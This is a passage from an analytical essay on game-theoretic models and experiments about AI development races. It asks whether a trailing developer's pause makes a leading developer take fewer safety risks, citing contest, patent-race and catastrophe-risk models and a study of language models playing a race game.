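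This rule of thumb would eliminate the underdog's advantage in the worked example. An underdog that spent half its valuation would commit to 0.5, the favourite's best response would also be 0.5, and the underdog's expected profit would be zero. Brookins and colleagues also describe an experiment from 2000 by Weimann, Yang and Vogt, in which the first mover should have spent enough to drive the other player out. Instead, first movers were either very aggressive or very tame. Some second movers spent nothing, as they should have, but others spent so much that both players could expect to lose money.

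The largest of these experiments, *Contests with sequential moves* (Nelson and Ryvkin, 2024), recruited 333 people at Florida State University. They played 25 rounds in changing groups of three equally strong players for a prize of 240 points. Some groups chose their efforts simultaneously, while others chose in two or three stages and everyone saw the earlier choices.

When one player went first and the other two followed together, the first should in theory have spent 90 and the followers 45 each. First movers spent 89 on average, but the followers spent 71. When the players moved one after another, the last should have spent 40 but spent 80, more than either of the others. Total spending should also have risen from 160 in the simultaneous contest to 189 in the three-stage one, but it fell from 255 to 206.

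Nelson and Ryvkin explain that later players responded aggressively and in kind to what they saw, and that first movers learned to allow for this. This offers a trailing developer some hope, since people who match aggression may also match restraint. But these players were equals, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a favourite would relax because an underdog had.

The game in *Fight or Flight*, by van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven, lets players drop out altogether. Each player knows its own strength but not its opponent's, and can fight, flee or wait. A player whose opponent flees gets a bonus on top of the prize. Theory predicts that if the bonus is moderate, weaker players will flee before others fight, which reduces the number of battles. The experiment supported the main predictions. So weak competitors sometimes quit early, but in this game they do it to avoid a fight, and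 their opponents get the prize without having to hold back in return.

### A disaster that strikes both sides

In the standard contest, players exert effort only to beat each other, so a favourite with no opponent could win with almost none. A leading AI developer has other reasons to hurry, so it would probably relax less than the favourite does.

More seriously, these models leave out a catastrophe that harms both players. The loser loses only what it has put in. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi come closest to including such a catastrophe by letting effort shrink the prize. In one of their examples, each player divides its resources between producing wealth and fighting over it, so more fighting leaves less wealth to win.

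The result about the order of moves then no longer holds. The two players may choose at the same time, or the favourite may go first. If the only downside of effort is the damage to the prize, there is never a unique equilibrium in which one particular player leads. One reason is that an underdog that holds back leaves a larger prize, which gives the favourite more reason to try to win it. Similarly, a pause that made winning the AI race safer would also make winning more attractive, so the leader might relax less.

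Even a shrinking prize leaves out part of the problem, because the loser gets nothing whatever its size, whereas a losing AI developer would care a great deal whether it survived. A crude way to include this is to suppose that each unit of effort by either player lowers both players' payoffs by an extra 0.5, whoever wins. In the worked example, if the players chose at the same time, the favourite's effort would then be 0.296 and the underdog's 0.148. If the underdog went first, it would choose only 0.021, and the favourite would respond with 0.146. If the extra harm were 1 per unit, the underdog should stop completely, rather than only cut back as in the economists' result.

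This calculation treats all effort as equally dangerous. A real developer can move staff and chips between training and safety testing without changing its total spending. A fall in the leader's total spending would offer little reassurance if the cut came from its safety budget.

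## How the gap between rivals affects the risks they take

Models of AI races, unlike models of contests, treat safety as a separate choice. Each developer decides how much speed to give up for safety, and its decision depends on how close its rivals are.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how much risk rival developers choose to take, which later researchers have extended. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended, whatever precautions the losers took.

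A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it measures the same thing as the winner's advantage. If enmity is 0.8, a team that loses to a safe winner gets 0.2.

### Why a wider gap lets the leader be safer

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work as intended with a probability of almost s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The trailing team has no reason to overtake as long as

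s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With enmity at 0.8, a gap of 0.2 gives the leader a safety level of 0.25, and a gap of 0.4 raises it to 0.5. At a gap of 0.8, the leader can take every precaution. The trailing team loses in all three cases. It affects the danger only because it would take fewer precautions if the leader gave it a chance to win.

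The formula also implies, although the three researchers don't say so, that the trailing team would gain by giving up some of its capability. Its payoff is s(1 − e), which is 0.05 at a gap of 0.2, 0.10 at a gap of 0.4 and 0.20 at a gap of 0.8. Falling further behind doesn't reduce its chance of winning, which was already zero. The team gains at any enmity between 0 and 1. At an enmity of exactly 1, a safe defeat is worth nothing to the team, so it has no reason to fall back.

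A promise would not work as well as a real loss of capability. Suppose the trailing team is 0.2 behind but promises to behave as if it were 0.4 behind, and the leader believes it and raises its safety to 0.5. The trailing team can now win with a safety level of just under 0.3, so breaking the promise is worth almost 0.3, compared with 0.1 for keeping it.

Some of the model's assumptions may make falling back look better than it is. The leader's only reason to hurry is its rival, so it adds safety whenever the gap grows. The highest score always wins, so a team that is behind cannot win through a lucky breakthrough. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed during the race.

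### More teams and more information

When there are more than two teams, the leader's safety depends on how far it is ahead of the runner-up. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, and enmity is again 0.8. If the team at 0.8 dropped out, the team at 0.7 would become the runner-up, and the leader's safety would rise only from 0.25 to 0.375.

Extra teams also tend to make a race closer. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with an enmity of 0.8.

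| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 38% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% | 27% | 60% |
| Every team's capability | 59% | 79% | 35% | 60% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. The researchers found one exception, when µ is high and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

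Armstrong and colleagues stress that information makes the race more dangerous, and teams in the table are safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. But when a team that already knows its own capability learns its rival's, it can take more care if the rival is far behind and will cut corners if the rival is close.

A trailing team that wants the leader to take fewer risks must therefore let it see the gap. When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), where c is its capability and e is the enmity between the teams. With enmity at 0.8, a leader with capability 1.0 chooses 0.56 and a trailing team with capability 0.8 chooses 0.44. If the trailing team secretly fell to 0.6, it would cut its own safety to 0.33, while the leader would still choose 0.56.

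### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied the model to two states and added luck. A state's chance of winning depends on how far its score exceeds its rival's and on a number, m, that they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 62 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 5, and a 73 percent chance at 10. As decisiveness grows, luck matters less and the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues use a similar curve for the frontrunner and the laggard in their model of a moratorium.

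More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small advantage is worth more. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take. It greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

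The next table solves their equations for two states that know each other's capabilities, again with an enmity of 0.8.

| Decisiveness | Gap | Leader's safety | Trailing state's safety | Trailing state's chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Trailing state's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 41% | 47% | 0.254 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 33% | 39% | 0.237 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 33% | 70% | 0.119 |
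| 10 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 22% | 56% | 0.128 |
| No luck | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0% | 75% | 0.050 |
| No luck | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0% | 50% | 0.100 |

A wider gap makes the leader more careful and a disaster less likely, however much luck affects the outcome. But the trailing state benefits only when luck matters fairly little. At a decisiveness of 5, it starts with a 41 percent chance of winning and loses more by falling further behind than it gains from a safer leader. Its payoff falls by 0.017 while the leader's rises by 0.115, almost seven times as much. A state in this position would not handicap itself for its own sake, but the leader could compensate it for doing so and still come out well ahead.

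Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version of the technology. Both states then take fewer precautions, because part of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival. If enmity is 0.8 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, the states choose 40 percent less safety when both states' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count. A trailing state that stopped its own dangerous tests would remove some of the risk even if the leader didn't respond.

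Luck also affects whether the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, this knowledge makes the race riskier when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. In a decisive race, a trailing state may therefore make the race riskier by revealing that it is close behind. It would do better to fall back before revealing its position, or to do both at once.

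A trailing state that hides its weakness can add to the race pressure that pausing is supposed to relieve, as the Soviet Union did in the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping that the United States would give up the race. But the United States, whose Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, built missiles rapidly to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

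By contrast, Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to race against powers that everyone knew were far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, but the cases are weak evidence for it because the two countries had other reasons for restraint, such as access to civilian nuclear technology and the risk of international retaliation.

### When a wider gap makes matters worse

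A wider gap makes the race safer in all the models so far, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found conditions in which it makes the race more dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy what it has or wait to understand the technology better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that waits long enough can master the technology and deploy it without risk, but its rival may deploy first.

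A simplified example shows why a trailing state might not wait. Suppose it expects the leader to win unless it acts now, and that it counts a disaster as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of e, its enmity toward the leader. If it deploys a crude version of its AI, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise the leader wins without a disaster. Waiting means a loss of e, while deploying means an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.6e, which is smaller if e is above 0.25. If e is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.58 from deploying and 0.8 from waiting.

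If the crude version has only a 2 percent chance of winning and the same 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, deploying it is worthwhile only if enmity is above about 0.83. A state with an enmity of 0.8 would therefore wait. A trailing state takes the risk when it badly wants to avoid defeat and its technology gives it a real chance of winning.

In the full model, the result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the crude version ends the race, whether by victory or by disaster. If this product is high, a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. The trailing state deploys early despite the risk, and the leader may do the same, partly to win before its rival causes a disaster. If the trailing state caught up, it would understand the technology better and could deploy an equally powerful version at less risk. If the product is lower, the trailing state waits, and a tie is more dangerous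 than a gap. If it is very low, neither state takes any risk.

Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. Those far behind accept defeat, and those who are level can win without cheating. Runners who are behind but close enough to win by cutting corners are the most tempted to do so.

If a trailing state slows its research but stays free to deploy what it already has, falling back a little could move it from a fairly safe tie to a position where it is tempted to gamble. It can avoid this by falling back so far that a gamble would be hopeless, or by giving up deployment as well as research. The states in the model can't make such a commitment. Export controls seem more likely than a voluntary pause to create the dangerous position, since they widen the gap without making the trailing state any more willing to lose.

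The three researchers also ask whether other countries should try to change the gap between two great powers. If a trailing power is tempted to gamble, others could make its position safer by helping it catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead. But the researchers warn against treating this as a general rule and suggest that reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model, may work better.

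Their results complicate Grace's argument that a developer can help by giving up the race and sharing its safety research. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster each time is below about 17 percent. Above 17 percent, the trailing state waits until it has caught up, and above 20 percent the leader holds back too. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start taking a risk they had previously refused. A much larger improvement would still help, so a developer that stops racing to work on safety may do better to share its results only once they are good enough to lower the overall risk.

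### What people did when they fell behind

In the models, states and companies calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han tested what people actually do. They recruited 471 participants online through Prolific, of whom 340 finished the experiment, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds.

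The player who had advanced further at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The prize was far larger than the 0.6 to 2.4 tokens that players earned in each round. A winner or tied player who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the ceiling for that version of the game multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk under the 60 percent ceiling.

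From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time under the 10 percent ceiling and 56 percent under both the 60 and 90 percent ceilings. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90 percent than at 60 but found no difference. They added the 10 percent version later.

They use only a chart to show how often players who were behind or ahead chose Unsafe, and the chart also separates the choices by what both players had done in the previous round. In their statistical analysis, after a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step ahead multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 0.74. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would therefore do so about 57 percent of the time when one step behind and 43 percent when one step ahead.

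This pattern is less general than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. Players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round chose it slightly more often when they were ahead. A simpler analysis that ignored how these factors combined found no drop in Unsafe choices among players who were ahead. Even after two Safe choices, the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. Position is hard to study in this game because choosing Unsafe puts players ahead.

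The rival's last move predicted choices better than position did. If a level player who had just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time after the rival chose Safe, that player would choose Unsafe about 65 percent of the time after the rival chose Unsafe. People also responded in kind in Nelson and Ryvkin's contests. If leaders do the same, they may answer a trailing developer's restraint with restraint of their own. The evidence is not strong, however. In another analysis, which allowed some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, the association was less than half as large and could have been due to chance (p = 0.057).

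In the version with the 90 percent ceiling, a player could do better by staying behind, because a setback never harms the loser. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies its rival. In a race of average length, the copier finishes half a step behind and earns 16.6 tokens. The winner collects 118.4 tokens but has a 90 percent chance of losing them all, so it can expect only 11.8. Under the 60 percent ceiling, the winner can expect 47.4, and the player who stays behind does worse than the winner.

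### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 study, tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17 percent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's and 33 percent of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54 percent was close to the human figure of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

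The researchers also ran races among three, four or five copies of the same model, using the two OpenAI models. In some races, they gave each player a persona, a sentence in its instructions describing its company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The table shows how often players chose Unsafe when they were leading or tied for the lead, and when they were alone in last place.

| Persona | GPT-5-nano, leading | GPT-5-nano, last | GPT-5.4-nano, leading | GPT-5.4-nano, last |
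|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% | 84% | 87% |
| Cautious | 6% | 12% | 3% | 0% (9 choices) |
| Moderate | 41% | 33% | 96% | 91% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 50% | 99% | 100% (18 choices) |

With no persona, GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place than in the lead. With a moderate or risk-seeking persona, it took more risks in the lead, perhaps because players who often chose Unsafe were more likely to be leading. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. The persona mattered much more. Across the seven models tested with a full range of personas, including two from outside the main comparison, switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

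The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. The researchers checked this in detail with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race and 17 percent of those that required calculating an expected payoff. When the researchers gave it the correct arithmetic for each choice, it chose Unsafe 61 percent of the time, up from 52 percent, although the rules hadn't changed.

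### Can a trailing side be expected to hold back?

Neither people nor language models showed a general tendency to hold back when they were behind, but the game gave them little reason to. A leader's carelessness could not hurt the trailing player, so the trailing player could not protect itself by making the leader feel safer. A company or state that fears a shared catastrophe has a motive that these players lacked. A better test would let a setback hurt both players and let the trailing player permanently give up some of its steps where the leader can see.

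The results suggest that a trailing developer should not rely on deciding each month whether to hold back. Each decision would renew the temptation to catch up, and people seem most likely to take risks just after seeing a rival take one, which a developer chasing a reckless leader would see repeatedly. Giving up chips or staff for a long period would require restraint only once, and it would be easier to agree to before the developer had fallen behind.

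## How the leader responds as the race unfolds

In most of the models so far, each side chooses its effort or safety level once. A real leader can watch its rival for months or years and change speed as the gap changes. Economists first studied races like this in the 1980s, with companies competing for a patent, and their results mostly suggest that a trailing developer can reduce race pressure by pausing. Recent models that add the risk of a disaster harming both sides give this idea less support. In one of them, the leader becomes less willing to slow down when the follower drops further back.

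### Patent races

In a patent race, research costs money and the first company to finish takes the prize. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a company that is behind would keep going. Their answer depends on whether it can "leapfrog" the leader, which means overtaking it in accumulated research rather than just making a lucky discovery.

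In their simplest model, leapfrogging is impossible and the prize is too small for two companies to race to the end without losing money. Even a tiny head start then makes the follower quit at once, although its chance of winning might be almost as good as the leader's. If both kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in worthwhile whatever its rival did. The follower would then have to quit, so it quits immediately to save money.

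Another of their models allows some leapfrogging, because each company sees its rival's progress one period late. In each period a company can stand still, take one step or take two, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Suppose the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The table gives the solutions to their equations for a leader three steps from the finish.

| Follower's position | Leader's average speed | Follower's average speed | Leader's expected profit | Follower's expected profit |
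|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| One step behind | 1.57 | 0.22 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Two or more steps behind | 1 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

When two companies are level, both sprint and spend most of what the prize is worth. A follower two steps behind gives up, and the leader continues at the cheapest pace. When the follower is one step behind, the outcome is partly random. If the leader never sprinted, the follower would sprint to catch up, but if the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the leader would be wasting money.

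A follower that is one step behind would lose nothing by dropping back another step, since it expects no profit in either position. The leader would then stop sprinting and gain about 1.2. This is close to what pausing from behind is meant to achieve. However, Fudenberg and colleagues warn that a follower's position would have some value if discovery were uncertain enough and news of a rival's progress slow enough.

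In this model, followers give up sooner when the leader learns of their progress faster. Halving the delay in this news halves the largest gap at which a follower will still compete, because the follower has less time to catch up before the leader notices.

Harris and Vickers (1985) found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, and that any effect of competition is confined to the first stage of the race. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added luck and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Together these results suggest that a close rival can reduce the pressure on the leader by falling back, but that a distant rival has already removed that pressure. Neither result gives the leader a reason to go slower than it would with no rival.

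The economist Jennifer Reinganum reached a contrary result in 1983: when an invention is uncertain and would largely displace the existing product, a challenger can invest more than the incumbent, because the incumbent would partly be replacing its own profits. A company that leads in sales may therefore hurry less than a newcomer with no existing profits to lose. If the newcomer stopped, the incumbent would face less pressure, but the newcomer would be giving up more.

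Laboratory races give the theory some support. Kassab and Xie (2025) varied the starting positions of randomly paired players and found that effort was highest when players were level, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. But an earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the 1987 model of the same name and mostly did not find the predicted link between effort and the gap between players. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close, and followers did not drop out as the gap widened.

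AI companies that fall behind don't always slow down either. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on key benchmarks. He moved resources from planned products to the response. OpenAI had been overtaken only narrowly, so its reaction fits the prediction that close rivals hurry.

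A leader may also slow down simply because it prefers to put work off. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025) models a leader that has made one of two necessary breakthroughs, faces a deadline and gives too much weight to immediate costs. The leader waits longest when it knows that its rival hasn't made a first breakthrough. If it can't see the rival's progress, it starts work earlier in case the rival has already made one. This gives a trailing company another reason not to hide its weakness. But the leader may not use the delay to work on safety.

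### A race past a safety threshold

Drew Fudenberg, one of the four economists behind the 1983 paper, returned to the subject in September 2026 with Andrew Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms can each choose any speed from 0, which is pausing, to 1, which is racing, and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Development itself costs nothing, and each firm continually earns

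profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β. A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can support. It rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than a firm's capability rises when it races. As long as the leader stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so the follower's capability doesn't affect it. A leader that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

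The paper compares a racing pattern, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing pattern. In the pacing pattern, the follower races until it draws level, and the leader chooses its best response to that. Once level, the firms advance together along the threshold. If they are above it, they pause until the threshold catches up, unless they are so far above it that racing on is worth more than waiting.

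Which pattern can last depends on the disaster rate, λ:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either pattern can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and constant racing can't.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two level firms when both race and when both pace. Racing makes their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so they prefer to race if the disaster rate is below that amount. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. By slowing to the speed of the threshold, the leader avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead, but gives up (1 − g)α of growth. If the risk rises with distance above the threshold, λ is the constant disaster rate that would make racing equally attractive.

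Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. With α at 2, β at 1 and g, the speed of safety research, at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so at a constant rate of 0.9 either constant pacing or constant racing can last. If g rises to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium at that rate. The model holds g fixed, but a trailing company might raise it by moving its staff to safety work and publishing the results.

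### Why a slower follower can make the leader race

In the paper's numerical example, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.9. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff then depends on what the follower does next. The table shows the payoffs per unit of the leader's initial profit. The first row is the paper's comparison of 0.3396 with 0.3448, and the second follows from the paper's formulas.

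| Follower's behaviour | Leader slows | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
| Always races | 0.340 | 0.345 |
| Races until level, then paces | 0.370 | 0.345 |

The leader will slow down only if it expects the follower to pace once they are level. It is willing to give up its lead for a safe and profitable future. The paper notes that if the follower slows down, the leader becomes less willing to wait for it, because the follower takes longer to catch up and that future is delayed.

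The leader's payoff from slowing down falls as the gap widens. It is 0.370 if the follower starts 0.1 behind, 0.353 at a gap of 0.2, and 0.339 at a gap of 0.4, which is less than the 0.345 from racing. The leader switches from slowing down to racing at a gap of about 0.29. A follower that let the gap grow from 0.2 to 0.4 before resuming the chase could therefore cause the leader to race when it would otherwise have slowed down.

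This is a serious challenge to pausing from behind, but it applies to a follower that intends to catch up later. If the follower instead stops for good, its pause raises the leader's payoff in both of the following cases but makes the leader slow down in only one. If the risk rises steadily with distance above the threshold, as in the paper's example, the leader gets 0.500 from pacing and 0.472 from racing, so it slows down. If the risk is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, the leader still gets 0.500 from pacing but 0.526 from racing, so it keeps racing.

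The leader has less reason to slow down in return when the follower's pause is unconditional, because it benefits from the pause either way. When the two firms pace together, each can threaten to race if the other breaks away. The paper proves that, under certain limits on the risk, this threat can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. A follower that had given up its chips to make its restraint believable could no longer threaten the leader in this way.

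### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. To represent this, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only after the lag, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create risk.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then build a lead before its rival responds. A longer detection lag gives it a larger lead, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. If the risk is too low for firms to want to pace together, pacing fails however short the lag is. Firms can pace together at any lag if the risk is very high. Between these levels, as long as the disaster rate never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing can survive only if the lag is no longer than a certain maximum.

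That limit is very sensitive to the risk. With the same values as before and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time, long enough for a cheat to gain a lead of 0.30. At a rate of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. Firms that think the danger is moderate therefore need to learn about each other's work much faster than firms that think it is high.

Delaying a public release would therefore be weak evidence that a trailing company has paused, because its next model could be nearly ready. The paper suggests that embedded outside evaluators, like those Amodei proposes, could shorten the lag.

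### When stopping is permanent

Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that advance at full speed until they choose to stop, after which they can never restart. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, while they keep earning money from what they have built.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past a ceiling, the point where a firm would stop if it were level with a rival that had just stopped. A firm that stops there knows the other will follow immediately. There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress.

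Their assumptions imply that stopping earlier never makes the other firm stop later, and can make it stop sooner. In one of their examples, firms compete for market share, and a one-unit lead gives a firm 73 percent of the market. The market also becomes more valuable to a firm as its own technology improves. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and rises as the frontier advances. The table shows the solutions to their equations when the follower stops at different levels.

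| Follower stops at | Leader stops at | Chance of disaster before the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 44% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 54% |
| 2 | 2.79 | 64% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 74% |
| 3.47 | 3.47 | 78% |

Here a wider gap does make the leader more cautious. A leader far ahead already has most of the market, so it has little market share left to gain by advancing. But even if the follower never starts, the chance of disaster is still 44 percent, because the leader also wants the larger profits that better technology brings.

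In this example, the follower does best by continuing to the ceiling, so no firm volunteers to stop early. The first firm to stop gains from stopping early only when competition is steeper, with a one-unit lead giving about 86 percent of the market. This gain resembles the underdog's gain from moving first in a contest.

The result also depends on the profit formula. With the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, another unit of capability raises the leader's profit by the same percentage however capable its rival is, so the leader stops at the same point however early its rival gives up. A follower's withdrawal slows the leader only if it reduces what the leader can gain by going further.

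Even this cooperation can break down if a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. In another example, where the ceiling is zero and both firms would ideally stop at once, racing forever can become an equilibrium if a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to detect. The firm that stops first loses ground during the delay, and the danger continues until its rival finds out.

The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to stop. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If detecting a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time, both can still agree to stop simultaneously. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below 0.56 units, proof arrives fast enough for a firm to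 stop first and expect a rational rival to follow. Pausing from behind requires one side to move first, so it benefits from faster detection even where a simultaneous agreement might not.

Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling may not hold if firms can resume after stopping. Rivals' threats to start again could keep a race going past the ceiling, or could lead firms to stop even earlier. Fudenberg and Koh also suspect that if a second firm near the frontier adds to the danger, its exit might embolden the leader by making the race safer. A trailing developer could then reduce the risk by leaving, but the leader would offset part of that reduction by going further.

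### Fear of the rival's first move

Other models address the decision to deploy a finished system. Qi assumes that a model improves with time and that the first company to release one gets a larger share of the market. Suppose the first gets 70 percent, future profits lose value at 10 percent a year, and a model reaches 63 percent of its possible quality after one year. Under Qi's formulas, competition leads companies to release after about four and a half months, when quality is 32 percent. A company that did not fear being beaten would wait 29 months and release at 91 percent. A close rival that credibly gave up the chance to release first could therefore give the leader much more time, at least if the leader used it to finish the same model. Qi also finds that companies can sustain a voluntary delay if everyone can see the commitments and detect violations.

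*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first version December 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about the same fear. It describes a "suicide region" in which players deploy a dangerous AI even though they expect the result to be worse than if nobody deployed it. A larger catastrophe doesn't deter them, because they expect to suffer it whichever of them deploys.

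A simplified example shows why the catastrophe does not affect the decision. Suppose the first to deploy gains 100 if its AI is safe and the other gets nothing. Whoever deploys, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each player 1,000. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200, or −120, while letting the rival deploy is worth −200. If the disaster costs 10,000, the figures are −1,920 and −2,000. The advantage of deploying first is 80 in both cases. Tan argues that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", would not slow the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

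The calculation assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, players instead decide beforehand whether to cooperate, and mutual restraint can be stable if the danger is large enough.

If the trailing player credibly could not deploy, the leader in the example would get −120 by deploying now and zero by waiting. It would wait, and a larger disaster would give it more reason to. The suicide region is therefore a weak argument against pausing from behind, because such a pause aims to remove the threat that creates the region. It is a stronger reason to doubt that fear alone would produce a pause, since a follower that could still deploy first would face the same calculation as the leader.

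### Which assumptions fit AI

The patent-race result requires research to be expensive and the main reward to come at the end. With no close rival, the leader saves money by taking longer to reach the same reward. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, development is free and each advance raises profits immediately, so the leader's only reason to slow down is its own safety. The leader also loses income whenever its rival advances, even if the rival never overtakes it.

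AI companies have features of both race models. Training a frontier system is very expensive, so a company without rivals might well do it less often. But companies sell each generation of systems and use the revenue and investment to build the next, which is closer to the newer race model. If two companies are a few months apart, a temporary pause by the second may only delay the point at which they could slow down together.

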